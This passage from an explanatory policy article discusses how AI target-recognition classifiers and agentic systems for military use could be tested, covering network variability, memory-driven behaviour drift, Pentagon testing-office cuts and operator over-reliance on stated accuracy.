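Testers would have to measure the alarm separately from the classifier. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 networks with the same design but different training, and found that accuracy on familiar images did not reliably predict how well unfamiliar ones could be detected. An alarm may also miss some kinds of oddity more often than others. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied marks and other oddities in 11,355 images. Alarms typically caught the subtler oddities more often if their colour resembled the part of the image that the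 network had learned to focus on. An alarm on the munition might therefore detect a strange vehicle but miss a smear on the lens.

### New software, old figures

Rainey and colleagues' experiment also shows why an update can make a table obsolete. They trained 50 networks with the same design and training images, differing only in their random starting values. The networks' accuracy on real images ranged from 70% to 87% at familiar angles and from 11% to 96% at the steeper angle. The steeper-angle test used only 114 images of two vehicle types, but chance in the sample can't explain a spread that wide.

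Two of the networks had scored 81% and 82% on the images that the researchers used to tune the training. At the steeper angle they scored 68% and 45%. If a developer retrained the munition's software and replaced one such network with the other, the headline figure would change by one point while the figure for steep angles changed by 23. Every row would need a new test after each update, and the table should identify the software version as clearly as the lot is identified when a dud rate is reported.

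Some systems change without an update. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps, choose their own sources and tools, and keep a memory. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced a network of such agents to search intelligence and present options to commanders, and promised rigorous testing.

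The study reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them. Testers assume, for instance, that they can specify the inputs in advance, that repeated trials come from a stable process, that results stay valid until someone declares a change, and that a human operator can step in. Agents weaken all eight assumptions. In one of the study's scenarios, an agent tracks ships from one watch to the next and stores its own guesses alongside sensor observations. Its behaviour shifts as the memory grows, but no software change is recorded, so nothing prompts a new test.

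The study doesn't cover simpler classifiers. A classifier that has stopped learning does better on several of these points because it gives the same answer to the same picture, has a fixed task and changes only when someone changes it. But testers still can't specify everything its camera will see, and if it passes its reports to an agent that picks targets, its table will cover only the first step.

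Richard and colleagues think testers can still support narrow claims. They suggest borrowing a practice from developers of self-driving cars, who state the types of road, weather and speed a car is designed for. They warn that a battlefield is harder to describe and that the enemy will try to undermine the description. They also want test evidence to expire under defined conditions, and someone to be responsible for the remaining uncertainty. The munition's table could, for example, lapse on a set date, at the first snowfall or when a new type of enemy vehicle appears. The study is based on documents and interviews rather than trials, and many of the methods it discusses have never been tried in command and control.

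Meanwhile, the Pentagon is pushing to adopt software faster. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, describe a Pentagon strategy from January 2026 that requires adopting the most advanced general-purpose models within 30 days of release. The strategy also created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by law. Kane and Chaudhry welcome the removal of many old barriers, but argue that the Pentagon has not built up its capacity to evaluate models that change constantly.

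### Who would do the testing

The Pentagon has also cut the office that oversees operational tests of its weapons. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), a memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dated 27 May, reduced the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) put the previous staff at 94. Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require, and that these hampered the rapid deployment of the best systems. He expected to save more than $300 million a year.

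GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programs on its 2025 list. The office has 45 staff, which means almost four programs per person, up from fewer than two. Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They said this raised the risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortcomings.

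Outsiders can now see less of the results as well. In August, Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the office had removed all public reports from its website. The office had published Excalibur's trial results in such a report. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected in a letter (Office of Senator Warren, 2026) that the law requires an unclassified version when a report is classified.

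None of these cuts targeted AI specifically, and the armed services still run their own tests. But a classifier's table would need far more trials than a howitzer's, as well as frequent retesting, so it would depend heavily on people with the time and expertise to check it. The Pentagon's office for the responsible use of AI was also short of staff. It had filled three of its ten authorised positions as of February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*.

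### How people use a stated accuracy

Even a correct table helps only if people use it sensibly. In 2019, Ming Yin and colleagues published online experiments in which members of the public predicted the outcomes of speed dates with help from a model. The model's stated accuracy and the accuracy participants observed both affected how often they changed their answers to match the model's. The effect of the stated figure also depended on what they had observed. This could be a problem for the munition, because its users may not discover its mistakes. If ten missions appear to go well, a commander may give less weight to a row showing a 10% false alarm rate.

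How much people know about AI also affects how far they rely on it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew more. The participants were not soldiers making decisions under fire, but the result suggests that a short briefing on the munition could do more harm than good.

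Richard and colleagues review other research on supervision, which found that as a system becomes more reliable in routine work, operators pay less attention to it and are less ready to act when something goes wrong. Explanations can make over-reliance worse. Richard and colleagues recommend recording how often operators reject a recommendation, and why, because an operator who approves almost everything has in effect handed the decision to the system.

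An instruction such as "operator confirms each attack" therefore needs testing as much as the software does. Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024), in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, point out that many systems rely on people to fix the machine's errors, but testers rarely check that they do. People may also overrule the machine when it is right. Software that is 95% reliable may do worse in practice than software that is 90% reliable if people work better with the second. Suppose operators never overrule a correct answer, but fix 20% of the first system's errors and 70% of the second's. Operator and software together would be right 96% of the time with the first system and 97% with the second.

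Measuring this is slow because it requires human participants. Developers can run thousands of pictures through a classifier overnight, but Helmer and colleagues expect that for most systems testers could get tens of participants at best. To fill one row of the table, testers might show 30 operators one false report each. Even if all 30 caught it, the true share of operators who would miss it could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence.
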